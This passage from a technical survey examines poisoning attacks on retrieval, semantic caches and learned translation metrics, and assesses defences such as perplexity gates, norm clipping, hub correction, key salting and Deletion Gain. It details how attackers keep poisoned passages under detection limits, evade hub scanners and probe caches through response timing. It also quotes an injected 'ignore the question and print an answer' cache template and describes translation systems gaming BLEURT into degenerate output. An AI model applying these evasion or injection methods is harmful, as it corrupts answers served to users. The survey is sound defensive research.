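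Qian went further and built the language check into the attack. The attacker knows the query and plants one passage for it, searching for text with high similarity and a GPT-2 perplexity of at most 50. A defender could realistically use that limit, because 95% of the honest Natural Questions passages have a perplexity below 48.6. The planted passages averaged 32.4, close to the average of 28.4 for honest passages, and 84.6% of them reached the top ten.

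When Qian then played the defender and applied the same limit of 50, the check caught only 8.7% of these passages, compared with 94.2% of those from Joint-GCG, an attack with no fluency constraint. The attacker had already discarded every passage that scored above 50, so in principle the check should have caught none. The defender used separately written software, and Qian attributes such catches to differences in how the two programs split and normalise text. The 8.7% therefore measures how well the attacker copied the defender's calculation more than how unnatural the passages are. It is also not far above the share of honest passages that the same limit rejects, which is nearly 5%.

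Qian's results suggest that lowering the perplexity limit or keeping it secret would not help a defender much. When the attacker's own limit was 30, the adversarial passages averaged 24.7, which is more predictable than the average honest passage, and 76.3% still reached the top ten. A defender who adopted a limit of 30 would reject roughly 40% of honest passages, if their perplexities follow a normal or log-normal curve. Changing the language model is no better, since 91.3% of a sample of the passages that passed with GPT-2 also passed a limit set for Llama-2-7B.

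People found the passages fairly natural as well. In Qian's study, ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents, 150 of each kind. They flagged as suspicious 14.7% of the *SilentRetrieval* passages, 7.3% of honest ones and 83.3% of those made with the 2023 method. The difference between *SilentRetrieval* and honest passages is not statistically significant at this sample size, though it may be real. The search model in these tests was Contriever, which is unusually easy to attack, so the hit rates may be lower elsewhere. Attacking a harder model might require text with higher perplexity, but nobody has shown that the increase would be large enough for the filter to catch it.

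### When the text comes from a language model

An attacker who wants to plant a false claim may not need an optimiser. PoisonedRAG is a well-known attack on LLMs that answer questions from search results. In one form, an LLM writes passages that support a wrong answer. Results for perplexity filters against this attack vary so widely that a single figure would be misleading.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 perplexity limit missed all the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. The same limit missed only 6.2% of the new passages that the researchers generated for a medical collection using the attack's template. They attribute the difference to the collection and the model that wrote the text. Qian re-implemented PoisonedRAG and measured an average perplexity of 412.6 on Natural Questions, which a filter would catch easily, so that version evidently produces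 quite different text from the original.

The original passages also show that a detector can score well above chance on AUROC, a common summary measure, and still block nothing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filter's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.77 on the passages that *Ranking Is Not Deciding* found it missed entirely. Those poisoned passages tended to have higher perplexity than clean ones, but not higher than the oddest clean passages, which a usable limit has to let through.

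Perplexity can even rank poisoned text as more natural than clean text. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), it separated LLM-written poison from clean text worse than chance. This makes sense because language models can often predict each other's text better than human writing. *TriShieldRAG* also makes the more basic point that these passages are well-formed but false, and no statistic about the surface of a text measures falsehood.

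### Poisoned cache keys

The common test set for caches gives the clearest comparison with a simpler method. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested conditional perplexity, which is the perplexity of the cache key given the incoming query, and of the query given the key. A genuine paraphrase should be easier to predict after the original question than a key with added text. They compared this with just raising the cosine threshold, and set both to reject a nominal 5% of legitimate hits. All figures are percentages.

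| | KCA | SCP | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entries blocked by conditional perplexity | 42.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Poisoned entries blocked by a higher cosine threshold | 95.5 | 37.2 | 24.0 |
| Attack success with no defence | 91.6 | 80.2 | 30.0 |
| Attack success with conditional perplexity | 53.1 | 78.8 | 27.8 |
| Attack success with a higher cosine threshold | 4.1 | 48.6 | 22.0 |

Conditional perplexity is worse in every column. On the two fluent classes it is no better than rejecting hits at random, since it blocks 2.4% and 4.6% of the poisoned entries while nominally rejecting 5% of the honest ones. It also adds 78.7 milliseconds to each hit, because the cache can't compute it before the query arrives, while a higher cosine threshold adds no latency.

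The result for KCA is surprising because these keys contain machine-optimised strings, which a perplexity check is supposed to catch. The optimiser had kept perplexity down for 299 of the 798 entries, but that explains only part of the failure. The check blocked about 339 entries, so even if all of those were among the 499 with no perplexity constraint, about 160 unconstrained entries still got through. A likely reason is that each key also contains an ordinary instruction, which dilutes the string's effect on the key's overall perplexity.

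*LaCache* reports similar results on its own attacks, all optimised to take perplexity into account. The percentages below are its attack hit rates, which exclude failed injections, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates above. The three SCP columns are for the templates that ask the LLM to print an answer, to ignore the question and print an answer, and to answer from a false background text.

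| | KCA | SCP, print | SCP, ignore and print | SCP, false background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| Perplexity of the query | 65 | 87 | 93 | 97 |
| Perplexity of query and response together | 52 | 58 | 72 | 41 |

Both filters reduced the legitimate hit rate from 100% to 95%, but the plain perplexity check did almost nothing against SCP. In the tests reported by *LaCache*, checking the query and response together worked clearly better, perhaps because the attacker can choose every word of the query but can only influence the answer. This combined check still let through between two fifths and almost three quarters of the attacks. If perplexity is useful in a cache, it is probably for checking whether the answer fits the question, which goes beyond checking for valid language.

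### Universal translations

Automatic graders have the same problem when someone optimises against them. Developers of translation software often use a learned metric, a model that scores a machine translation by comparing it with a human reference. Some of these metrics, such as BLEURT, are trained to predict a score from the pair of texts instead of comparing two separate embeddings. BLEURT can still give a high score to text with the wrong meaning, and its failures are useful here because they include both fluent and non-fluent text.

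Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation systems to maximise one metric at a time and tracked the others. When they maximised BLEURT for English to German, the system began to translate unrelated sentences as the same clumsy German hotel review, which praised the location and the helpful staff. Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The review scored 0.83 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 against the single letter "a". Meanwhile, BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences, fell to zero.

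A validity check might not reject this text. A language identifier would presumably accept it, because it is in German, the language the grader expects. A strict grammar check might flag the garbled word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"), but most of the rest is ordinary vocabulary from hotel reviews. Yan and colleagues found many such reviews in the data used to train translation systems, and suggest that they are the source of both the wording and BLEURT's tolerance of it. A validity model trained on similar data could also accept the text.

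A different metric, BARTScore, rates translations by the probabilities that a language model assigns when generating text. Maximising it for German-to-English translation produced "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Perplexity comes from the same sort of probabilities, and it falls when a word is repeated several times in a row because each further repetition is easy to predict. A gate that rejects only high perplexity would tend to pass such text, so the operator also needs a lower limit or a rule against repetition. Either would be easy to add in this case.

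Yan and colleagues had more success with repairs that tie the output to the reference. The collapse stopped when they trained on BLEURT together with either BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, or COMET, another learned metric. They measured variety by the entropy of the test translations, which is low when many are identical. It was 6.58 for BLEURT alone and 11.55 for both combinations, the same as for human translations. Adding a penalty for each word that departs from the reference also worked when the BLEURT part had a weight of 0.4 or 0.6.

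That penalty is combined with the score in a weighted sum, the rule that did worst in the earlier table. The rule works better here because the penalty also depends on the reference. A fluent hotel review has high validity whatever the source sentence, but it gets a heavy penalty when the reference is about sunshine. The test is limited because Yan and colleagues did not search specifically for text that fools a combination, and they note that comparing metrics cannot reveal a defect that all of them share.

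COMET remained stable in these experiments, but it has simpler faults. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) lists empty output and output in the wrong language among the inputs that cause problems. Validity checks suit both cases. A program can give an empty translation a score of zero without using a model, and a language identifier can flag a French answer to a request for German. These checks are worth adding because they remove definite errors with little extra work, but neither would have flagged the hotel review.

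### Honest text that fails the check

A validity check rejects unusual text, including much that is legitimate. Short texts are the simplest case. Suppose a five-token query contains a rare surname with a loss of 12, and the other four tokens each have a loss of 3. The average loss is 4.8 and the perplexity is about 122. In an otherwise ordinary 200-token passage, the same surname raises the perplexity only from 20 to 21. A perplexity limit of 50 would reject the query and accept the passage, though the name is equally legitimate in both.

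The remedy is to set separate limits for different lengths, but this makes the limit for short texts very loose. Cache keys are often short questions, so a cache would mostly have to rely on that loose limit.

Code and tables don't look like prose. A table of part numbers may be the most useful passage in a technical manual, but it is a nearly random series of digits to a model trained mainly on prose. Acceptability classifiers have the same problem, because a table has no grammar to judge. An operator can detect such material and exempt it or give it a separate limit, but an attacker may then be able to disguise a string as code.

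Text in another language has a similar effect on a model trained mainly on English. Running a language identifier first lets the operator choose a suitable model and limit for each language. For languages with little training data, even the best available model may assign low probability to ordinary sentences. People also mix languages within a sentence, which a single language label doesn't describe well.

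Writing by non-native speakers could have higher or lower perplexity, because grammatical mistakes raise it and a smaller vocabulary lowers it. An acceptability classifier is a greater risk, since it is trained to find grammatical mistakes. A job applicant or student should not lose marks in a document comparison for a missing article, unless the grader is supposed to assess grammar. The same applies to dialect and spelling mistakes.

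How much these errors matter depends on what happens after a rejection. A false rejection in a cache makes one user wait for a fresh answer, while one in a search engine hides a passage from everyone. MS MARCO, a standard search collection, has 8.8 million passages, so a gate with a 5% false-positive rate would remove about 440,000 of them to catch perhaps ten adversarial ones. An operator would do better to send suspicious passages for further checks, or to apply the gate only to new contributions from unknown users. The operator can compute each passage's perplexity once, when it enters the collection, so the check need not slow down searches.

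Any perplexity limit also needs testing on the kind of text it will be used to filter. Qian reused the Natural Questions limit on MS MARCO, where non-adversarial passages have a similar average perplexity (30.2, compared with 28.4 for Natural Questions). The average for legal contracts or chat messages could differ much more.

### What a gate would have changed in the contest

The prompt-recovery contest is close to the best case for a validity gate. All the guesses were short instructions, so the organisers could have required plain English, and honest entrants who knew the rule in advance would have had little trouble complying. It is also difficult to hide odd tokens among ordinary ones in a short guess. Five odd tokens with a loss of 10 each, added to ten ordinary ones with a loss of 3 each, push the perplexity to about 207. A gate would probably have blocked both Yüksel's string and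 the winning team's guesses, which had an adversarial string appended.

A gate for valid language would have lowered the achievable score by the difference between the best nonsense and the best fluent alternative. For the winning team, that difference was at most the 0.05 it gained from its string, and perhaps less, because a generic English phrase in its place might have kept part of the gain. The gate would not have reduced the 0.63 for a single fixed English sentence.

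Entrants would also have adapted, perhaps by running an automated search that keeps only strings the classifier accepts. Such a search might have found better generic sentences than people found by hand, or gibberish that the classifier wrongly accepts. The organisers could have made the gibberish harder to find by keeping the classifier secret, but not the generic sentences.

In Yüksel's sea-shanty example, "Make this text better" outscored guesses that were closer to the hidden prompt, and even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this.

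## Changing how the vectors are compared

An operator can also change the calculation that turns two vectors into a score, which may help against vague but fluent guesses too. Most of these changes take little compute because they need no second model and leave the embedding model unchanged.

### Limiting vector length

When the score is a dot product, a passage can rise in the ranking simply by having a long vector. Norm clipping shortens every vector that is longer than a chosen limit a, the norm of a vector being its length. The operator replaces each passage's embedding E(p) with

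E_clip(p) = E(p) × min(‖E(p)‖, a) / ‖E(p)‖

A vector of length *a* or less stays the same, and a longer one is shortened to length *a* but keeps its direction. Zhong and colleagues, who tested this defence against their own attack, print the fraction upside down. This is presumably a misprint, because the inverted fraction would make long vectors longer.

In the earlier example, a passage midway between two queries outranked an exact match by 1.73 to 1 because its vector was twice as long. Limiting vector length to 1 lowers the passage's score to 0.87, so the exact match ranks first. A limit of 1.5 lowers the score only to 1.30, so the passage still ranks above the exact match. The limit therefore has to be close to the length of vectors from non-adversarial text.

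Zhong and colleagues tried several limits on the original Contriever with 50 adversarial passages. Retrieval accuracy here is the percentage of Natural Questions queries with a correct passage in the top 20 without an attack.

| Limit a | Attack success (%) | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4 | 56.7 |
| 2.25 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.75 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
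| Cosine | 0.0 | 49.8 |

Limiting vector length to 1.75 stops nearly all of these attacks and lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. The loosest limit, 2.25, lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, so some non-adversarial passages must have longer vectors and benefit from the extra length. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the limit tightens, so the slightly higher accuracy at 1.75 than at neighbouring limits may be due to chance. Using cosine similarity lowers accuracy by 6.9 points on this model but has no effect on models that already scale their output to length one.

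These results overstate how well the defence works, because the attackers built their passages to maximise the unclipped dot product. Zhong and colleagues reason that no passage can point in nearly the same direction as a wide range of queries, so the attacker has to rely mainly on length. An attacker who knew about the limit would stop increasing length at a and optimise direction instead. Later attacks succeeded on models that use the cosine, which ignores length, so the 0.0% in the last row means only that these particular passages failed. Zhong and colleagues also expect unusual length to be a weaker sign of an attack when the attacker targets a narrower set of queries, or when the search model compares several vectors per text, as ColBERT does.

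Clipping is still worth considering in any system that ranks passages by dot product. The operator clips each vector once, when the passage enters the collection, so searches are no slower. Clipping would have made no difference to the prompt-recovery contest or to a semantic cache that uses the cosine.

### Subtracting the mean

Mean subtraction, or centring, takes away the advantage of pointing towards the mean embedding by subtracting the mean before comparing the vectors:

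centred score = cosine(E(x) − μ, E(y) − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding of a large sample of typical texts. If the two targets at 0 and 60 degrees make up the whole sample, they point in opposite directions after centring. A guess midway between them then has a cosine of 0 with both. A copy of one target scores 1 against that target and −1 against the other, so it also averages 0. Before centring, the midway guess averaged 0.87 and the copy averaged 0.75. If the scorer also treats negative scores as zero, the copy averages 0.5 and the midway guess still averages 0.

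The effect on a search is easiest to see with a dot product. For a query embedding q and a document embedding d,

(q − μ)·(d − μ) = q·d − μ·d − μ·q + μ·μ

The last two terms are the same for every document, so the ranking depends on q·d − μ·d. This lowers each document's score by its similarity to the mean, which is highest for generic text. It works only if the operator centres the queries. Centring only the documents gives q·d − q·μ, which subtracts the same amount from every document and leaves the ranking unchanged.

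Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, proposed centring because texts close to the mean tend to become hubs. Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, centred word embeddings and also removed the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Both papers deal with ordinary data, not text written to exploit the mean.

An attacker who knows about centring can subtract the same mean and search again. Centring on a general sample also leaves narrower groups of vectors clustered. Questions about Harry Potter, for example, still point in roughly the same direction after the operator subtracts the average of all questions, so an attacker can still aim a passage at the mean of that group. The sample also has to resemble the real traffic, because a mean computed from news articles, for instance, could be a poor centre for chat prompts.

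### Rescaling against a baseline

A simpler adjustment leaves the vectors alone and changes the scale of the score:

s′ = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling maps the baseline b, the score that a worthless match would get, to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. BERTScore, the word-by-word metric that helped stabilise the translation systems, offers this rescaling as an option to make its scores easier to read, and calculates the baseline from unrelated sentences.

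Yüksel's example scores show the effect of cubing. Each is the cube of a cosine similarity with the prompt "Convert this text into a sea shanty". The table's example of a worthless match is "Improve this text", which doesn't mention shanties.

| Guess | Contest score | Cosine | Rescaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.94 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.901 | 0.966 | 0.78 |
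| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 | 0.861 | 0.10 |
| Make this text better. | 0.621 | 0.853 | 0.05 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.609 | 0.848 | 0.01 |
| Improve this text. | 0.604 | 0.846 | 0 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.593 | 0.840 | −0.03 |

The near-exact paraphrase keeps almost all of its score, while "Convert this text into a song" drops to 0.10. But "Make this text better" still scores higher than the guesses about song lyrics and rap. The formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number, so the order of the scores doesn't change. The order of average scores doesn't change either, so a contest based on the average cosine would have the same winner with or without a baseline.

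For the same reason, a cache with threshold τ accepts the same matches as one that uses rescaled scores and a threshold of (τ − b)/(1 − b). Rescaling is useful mainly when an operator changes models. If b is the earlier average for unrelated statements (0.685 for E5 and 0.016 for MiniLM), a rescaled threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine of 0.87 for E5 and 0.61 for MiniLM.

Subtracting a constant baseline can change which guess scores highest if the scorer then applies a curve, such as the contest's cube. When two targets are 60 degrees apart, cubing alone gives a guess midway between them an average of 0.65, and a copy of one target 0.56. With a baseline of 0.5 subtracted before cubing, the midway guess averages 0.39 and the copy 0.50. The contest organisers could have used this to discourage vague guesses, but it would also have sharply lowered the scores of honest ones. "Convert this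 text into a shanty" would have scored 0.47 instead of 0.90.

A baseline changes a ranking directly only if it differs from text to text. One natural choice is each document's average similarity to a sample of queries. If μ is the mean of those queries, the average dot product is μ·d, the same penalty that centring on μ imposes. Hub corrections refine this idea by measuring more carefully how close a document is to everything else.

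### Correcting for hubs

A hub is near many queries, so its closeness to any one of them means little. Mutual proximity, which Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, accounts for this. It scores a query q and a document d by the probability that another text is both farther from q than d is and farther from d than q is.

Suppose there are 1,000 other texts. A hub may be the nearest document to q, but if 400 texts are closer to the hub than q is, the mutual proximity of q and the hub is at most 0.6. For a genuine match, two texts might be closer to q than the match is, and three might be closer to the match than q is. Its mutual proximity with q is then at least 0.995, so it ranks above the hub.

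Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) needs only the nearest neighbours. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) used it in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* to match words across languages. In a search it becomes

CSLS(q, d) = 2 cosine(q, d) − r(q) − r(d)

where r(d) is the average cosine between the document and its k nearest queries, and r(q) is the average between the query and its k nearest documents. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.80 with the query and an r(d) of 0.78, while a genuine match has a cosine of 0.75 and an r(d) of 0.60. Leaving out r(q), which is the same for both, the hub scores 0.82 and the genuine match 0.90.

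Query-bank normalisation is a more recent method, designed for searches across different media, such as finding an image from a caption. The operator collects a bank of typical queries and records which items come first for at least one of them. For each item, the system also stores its similarities p₁, …, p_K to the K closest queries in the bank. When the top result for a new query is one of the recorded items, the system replaces the similarity s of each candidate with

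e^(βs) / (e^(βp₁) + … + e^(βp_K))

where β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 20 and K = 10, a hub with a similarity of 0.45 to the new query and to all ten stored queries gets 0.10. An item with a similarity of 0.40 to the new query and to one stored query, but only 0.10 to the other nine, gets 0.98.

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tested this correction against deliberately built hubs. They slightly altered the pixels of an image to move its embedding towards the mean embedding of 100 random captions, then added the image to a collection of 5,000. The search ranked images by cosine similarity. On average, one altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions (85.1%), while the strongest natural hub came first for 102.

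Query-bank normalisation cut the rate at which these universal hubs ranked first from 85.1% to zero and moved their median rank from 1 to about 700. It also helped slightly when there was no attack, raising the share of captions whose top-ranked image was correct from 48.4% to 49.9%.

The correction had little effect on hubs aimed at a single concept. The researchers grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and built hubs for individual clusters. These hubs came first for 100% of the captions in their own cluster without the correction and 95.3% with it. For hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word, the share fell only from 28.6% to 22.9%. The researchers did not take the correction into account when building any of these hubs.

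The correction fails because it relies on how close an item is to typical queries, and few typical queries concern the attacker's concept. A hub for mountain sports looks much like a genuine picture of a climber, close to a few stored queries and far from the rest. The correction did remove most of the accidental matches, reducing the share of all captions for which the cluster hubs came first from 8.6% to 0.1%. That helps people searching for other things but makes the hub harder to notice.

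Universal hubs are probably less of a threat to text search than to image search, because an attacker can make many tiny changes to an image but has to replace whole words in a text. Zhang, Suya and colleagues also found that a hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries in image-to-image search with the same model. The text attacks described earlier worked much better on one topic than on every subject, so the attacks that matter most for text are those aimed at a single topic, and hub correction is weakest against these.

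The correction also takes a lot of computation in a collection that changes often, because the stored similarities have to be recalculated whenever someone adds an item. If the operator recalculates them only occasionally, new hubs stay uncorrected until the next recalculation. With a variant that is over 100 times faster, universal hubs appeared in the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full version.

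### Scanning a collection for hubs

Instead of adjusting every score, an operator can look for hubs and remove them. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner that does this in four main steps:

1. It assembles test queries from randomly chosen items and from the centres of clusters of items, adding real user queries if the operator has them.
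2. It runs each query and counts how often each item appears among the top k results, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
3. It measures how far each count lies above the median, relative to the median distance of all counts from that median. Hubs have such extreme counts that they would distort an ordinary mean and standard deviation.
4. It combines this result with other signs of a hub and ranks the items for human review.

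The most useful of the other signs is how evenly an item's appearances are spread over different subjects. The scanner groups the queries into clusters and calculates the entropy of the item's appearances across them, scaled from 0 to 1. Universal hubs scored 0.92. The scanner also checks whether the item keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries, and whether the collection contains near-duplicates of it.

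Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections with about 5,000 items. The scanner's first ten flagged items included nine of the ten hubs, and its first 20 included all ten. In a financial text collection of about the same size, the first five flagged items were the five planted hubs. These hubs seem to have been vectors optimised directly, not embeddings of actual text. Real passages might be somewhat weaker hubs, which would make them less harmful but also harder to find.

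To estimate false alarms, the researchers scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Of these, 99.9% scored below 5.0 and none reached 10, whereas planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. That gap is encouraging, but the hubs came from collections of about 5,000 items and the ordinary passages from a collection of a million. A hub planted in the larger collection might appear less often among the top matches, because more of the other passages would also match well.

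Hubs aimed at one subject can again go unnoticed. They scored 0.06 for spread, as expected of an honest item on a single subject. In another test, the researchers planted ten such hubs alongside 15 harmless universal ones. When they reviewed only the top ten items, they found none of the targeted hubs, because universal hubs took all ten places. The targeted hubs still ranked well above ordinary items, with an AUROC of 0.995, so a longer review would have found them.

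The scanner found all ten targeted hubs when it used only queries on their subject. An operator who doesn't know which subject is under attack has to scan each one. One of the image collections has 5,010 items and 101 categories of food, so reviewing ten items for each category could mean up to 1,010 reviews. It would be more practical to scan a few sensitive subjects, such as medical advice, and to review only recently added items.

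Habler and colleagues did not test attackers who try to evade the scanner. Such an attacker could spread the attack over many passages that each appear for only a few queries. A passage built for one exact query isn't a hub, so counting its appearances would reveal little. The count also becomes less useful when hubs make up a large part of the collection, because they change what looks normal. Its AUROC was perfect when hubs made up at most 2% of a collection but averaged 0.82 at 30%. An operator would probably notice an attack that large in other ways.

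### What the two vectors leave out

No formula applied to the two vectors can recover a detail that the embedding model discarded, such as a small addition that makes a cached answer wrong. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues make this argument with information theory and then test how much a better formula could achieve.

They trained a simple classifier to predict from the embeddings of a cache key and a query whether the stored answer was safe to reuse. The training data included KCA and SCP attacks but no CAP attacks, which are fluent rewrites. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier blocked 61.5% of the CAP matches that would have delivered a poisoned answer. Raising the cosine threshold blocks about 27% of such matches, judging by its effect on CAP's success rate. Cosine similarity evidently ignores much of the useful information in the embeddings.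 But the classifier needed labelled examples of attacks and still missed nearly two in five of the harmful CAP matches.

### Adding a secret to the text

Key salting changes what goes into the embedding model. The cache chooses a short random string, the salt, and keeps it secret. It puts the salt in front of every text before embedding it, so the comparison becomes

cosine(E(salt + k), E(salt + q))

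where k is the cache key and q is the new query. The method borrows its name from password storage, where a system mixes a random value into each password before hashing it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested five-token salts as a defence against their own key collision attack. A salt at the start of the text reduced the attack's hit rate by 19.2 percentage points, and a salt at the end reduced it by 9.5. A template that labelled the salt worked best, reducing the hit rate by 21.0 points. The hit rate without a salt was 83% to 87%, so most attempts still succeeded with one.

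On the common test set, Zhang, Yao and colleagues got much better results with a salt at the start. The table shows the percentages of poisoned entries blocked by key salting and by raising the cosine threshold, at nominal false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

| | KCA | SCP | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key salting, 5% | 100.0 | 61.4 | 37.5 |
| Higher cosine threshold, 5% | 95.5 | 37.2 | 24.0 |
| Key salting, 1% | 96.7 | 40.6 | 10.5 |
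| Higher cosine threshold, 1% | 56.9 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

The two studies' results probably differ so much because they set the threshold differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept the cache's original matching threshold. Adding the same words to two texts tends to make them more similar, so an unchanged threshold may be easier to pass with a salt than without one. Zhang, Yao and colleagues set a new threshold for the salted scores. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a stricter threshold blocks nearly all KCA entries even without a salt. The salt's own effect is clearer at 1%, where it raises the KCA block rate from 56.9% to 96.7%.

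Salting works against optimised strings because the attacker picks tokens that together move the vector of one particular text towards the target. A salt changes the context of every token, and therefore the token vectors that the model combines, so the string no longer has quite the same effect. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't correct for this.

A fluent rewrite scores high because it asks nearly the same question as the victim, not because of such a precise effect, and putting the same salt in front of both texts doesn't change that. Legitimate paraphrases must still match after salting for the cache to work, and whatever keeps them close will tend to keep a fluent rewrite close too. With salting, 18.4% of CAP attacks and 27.6% of SCP attacks still succeeded from end to end, compared with none of the KCA attacks. Requiring several embedding models to agree has a similar weakness.

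The benefit for CAP is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its block rate is 27% to 51%, which overlaps the interval of 17% to 36% for the higher cosine threshold. Across five salts, the average block rates were 34.9% for CAP and 58.7% for SCP, so the salt in the main comparison was slightly better than average. Placing the salt at the end of the text lowered the averages to 26.5% and 50.2%.

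The KCA entries in the test set are fixed, and the attackers optimised them without a salt. Someone who expected salting could look for strings that work with many salts, or test candidates on the live cache and infer hits from response times. Zhang, Liu and colleagues use live testing in one version of their attack, though they describe it as slow and easy to detect. The perfect block rate for KCA therefore applies to attackers who did not expect a salt.

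Salting is still worthwhile for most shared caches because it adds only a few tokens to each text and needs no extra model. The operator has to choose a new threshold using salted examples of honest matches. If the salt leaks, the operator has to pick a new salt and embed every stored key again.

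## Altering the text or the model slightly and scoring again

Two texts can have a high similarity score for different reasons. An honest paraphrase of a question scores high because nearly all of it means the same thing as the question, while a manufactured match often scores high because of one part of the text or a few fragile tokens. Deleting some words or slightly disturbing the embedding model can therefore change the two scores differently. Safeguards based on this idea need no labelled attacks and no check of whether a text looks natural, but they do depend on an assumption about how the attacker built the text.

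### Deletion Gain

Zhang, Yao and colleagues designed Deletion Gain for semantic caches. Under the common test set's assumption that the LLM correctly answers every honest rephrasing of the victim's question, the attacker must add something to get a wrong answer. A poisoned key therefore consists of a rewrite, which paraphrases the victim's question, and a residual, which produces the wrong answer.

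One of their examples is the key "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" The year is the residual. Since the victim's question doesn't contain it, deleting it should bring the key closer to that question. Deleting words from an honest paraphrase usually removes some of its meaning and lowers the score. Deletion Gain measures the best result that any deletion achieves:

DG(k, q) = max over s of cosine(E(s), E(q)) − cosine(E(k), E(q))

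Here k is the cache key, q is the incoming query, and s ranges over shortened versions of the key. The cache flags a match when the gain exceeds a cut-off η.

Suppose the cache has a similarity threshold of 0.90. A poisoned key scores 0.91 against the query, and its best shortened version scores 0.95, for a gain of 0.04. A benign key scores 0.93, and its best shortened version scores 0.92, for a gain of −0.01. Both keys pass the threshold, but only the poisoned one has a positive gain. If the benign key had also scored 0.91, with the same gain of −0.01, no cosine threshold could separate the two keys, but their gains would still differ. The real cut-offs for gain were far below 0.04, at about 0.0026 for one question collection and 0.0002 for the other.

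Deletion Gain needs both comparisons in its formula. Its AUROC on CAP, the fluent rewrites in the common test set, is 0.963. This falls to 0.469, about the same as guessing, in a version that ignores the incoming query, and to at most 0.627 in versions without the full key's score. Erase-and-check, an older method, deletes the end of a prompt and runs a harmful-content classifier on what remains. It tests a single text, so it cannot measure how a key relates to a query.

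### Finding the part to delete

The residual's starting point is unknown, so the cache searches for it by splitting the key into segments and trying every run of consecutive segments except the whole key. Four segments give nine shortened versions: four single segments, three pairs and two triples. The default search divides the key twice, once into four roughly equal parts and once into two-word segments. The four-part division suits long residuals, and the two-word division places a boundary close to short ones. For keys of more than 32 words, 16 equal parts replace the two-word segments, giving 135 versions.

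Every version is an unbroken piece of the key, so the search can remove text from the start, the end or both, but it can't cut a phrase out of the middle. An attacker might therefore try to spread the residual through the question.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues prove that the search does not have to find the rewrite exactly. Let r be the rewrite and let γ be its advantage over the full key:

γ = cosine(E(r), E(q)) − cosine(E(k), E(q))

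Scale all embeddings to length one, and suppose some shortened version lies within a distance ε of the rewrite. Then

DG(k, q) ≥ γ − ε

Moving a vector by a distance ε changes its dot product with a unit vector by at most ε, so the shortened version loses at most ε of the rewrite's advantage. The gain is therefore positive whenever ε is smaller than γ.

This condition is strict. In the CAP entries that put the residual after a compressed question, the median γ was 0.019. Two unit vectors are within that distance only if their cosine is at least 0.9998. The highest-scoring version typically had a cosine of 0.994 with the rewrite, a distance of about 0.11, so the proof does not cover that version. Its gain still exceeded the cut-off in 97.0% of these entries. The bound is for the worst case, in which the whole error points away from the query. This rarely happens, and the best version was often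 closer to the query than the rewrite was. The evidence that the search works is therefore mainly experimental.

The researchers chose the default division because it had the highest block rate on the hardest of the three attack classes. When they repeated the choice on random halves of the questions, it had the highest rate 198 times out of 400, and no other division did so more than 64 times. The choice is reasonably stable, but the results below may slightly overstate how well it performs.

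### Checking the effect on the answer

Deletion Gain often rejects legitimate matches when the key contains harmless extra words, such as polite phrases. If someone writes "Please tell me" before a question, deleting those words brings the key closer to the next person's version. On benign keys with such additions, Deletion Gain alone rejected between 47.7% and 94.3% of legitimate matches. The rate was highest when the key was the incoming query plus a polite phrase, because deleting the phrase left an almost perfect match.

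The Answer Check tests whether the deleted text affected the stored answer. A polite phrase shouldn't change the answer, whereas the residual exists to change it. The cache could test this directly by sending the shortened key to the LLM, but that would cost an extra call. It looks instead for signs that the answer repeats the deleted text. If y is the stored answer and s* is the shortened version with the highest score, the first sign is the answer deletion loss:

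ADL = cosine(E(k), E(y)) − cosine(E(s*), E(y))

ADL is high when the deletion makes the key less similar to the answer. The second sign, Echo, is the number of words in the deleted text that also appear in the answer but not in the incoming query, ignoring common function words. The cache rejects a match only if Deletion Gain flags it and either ADL exceeds its cut-off or Echo is at least 1.

The Blackwell key has a gain of 0.022, and the stored answer repeats "1945", so the cache rejects it. The benign key "Please tell me. what is the longest english word in the dictionary" has a larger gain, 0.048. But its answer contains none of the deleted words, and the deletion makes the key more similar to the answer, so the cache serves that answer.

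With the Answer Check, the false-positive rate on keys with harmless additions fell to between 5.7% and 12.9%, still above the intended 5%. Raising the cosine threshold worked less well for the fixed polite phrases, with a false-positive rate of up to 19.3%, but better when the key repeated the incoming query exactly.

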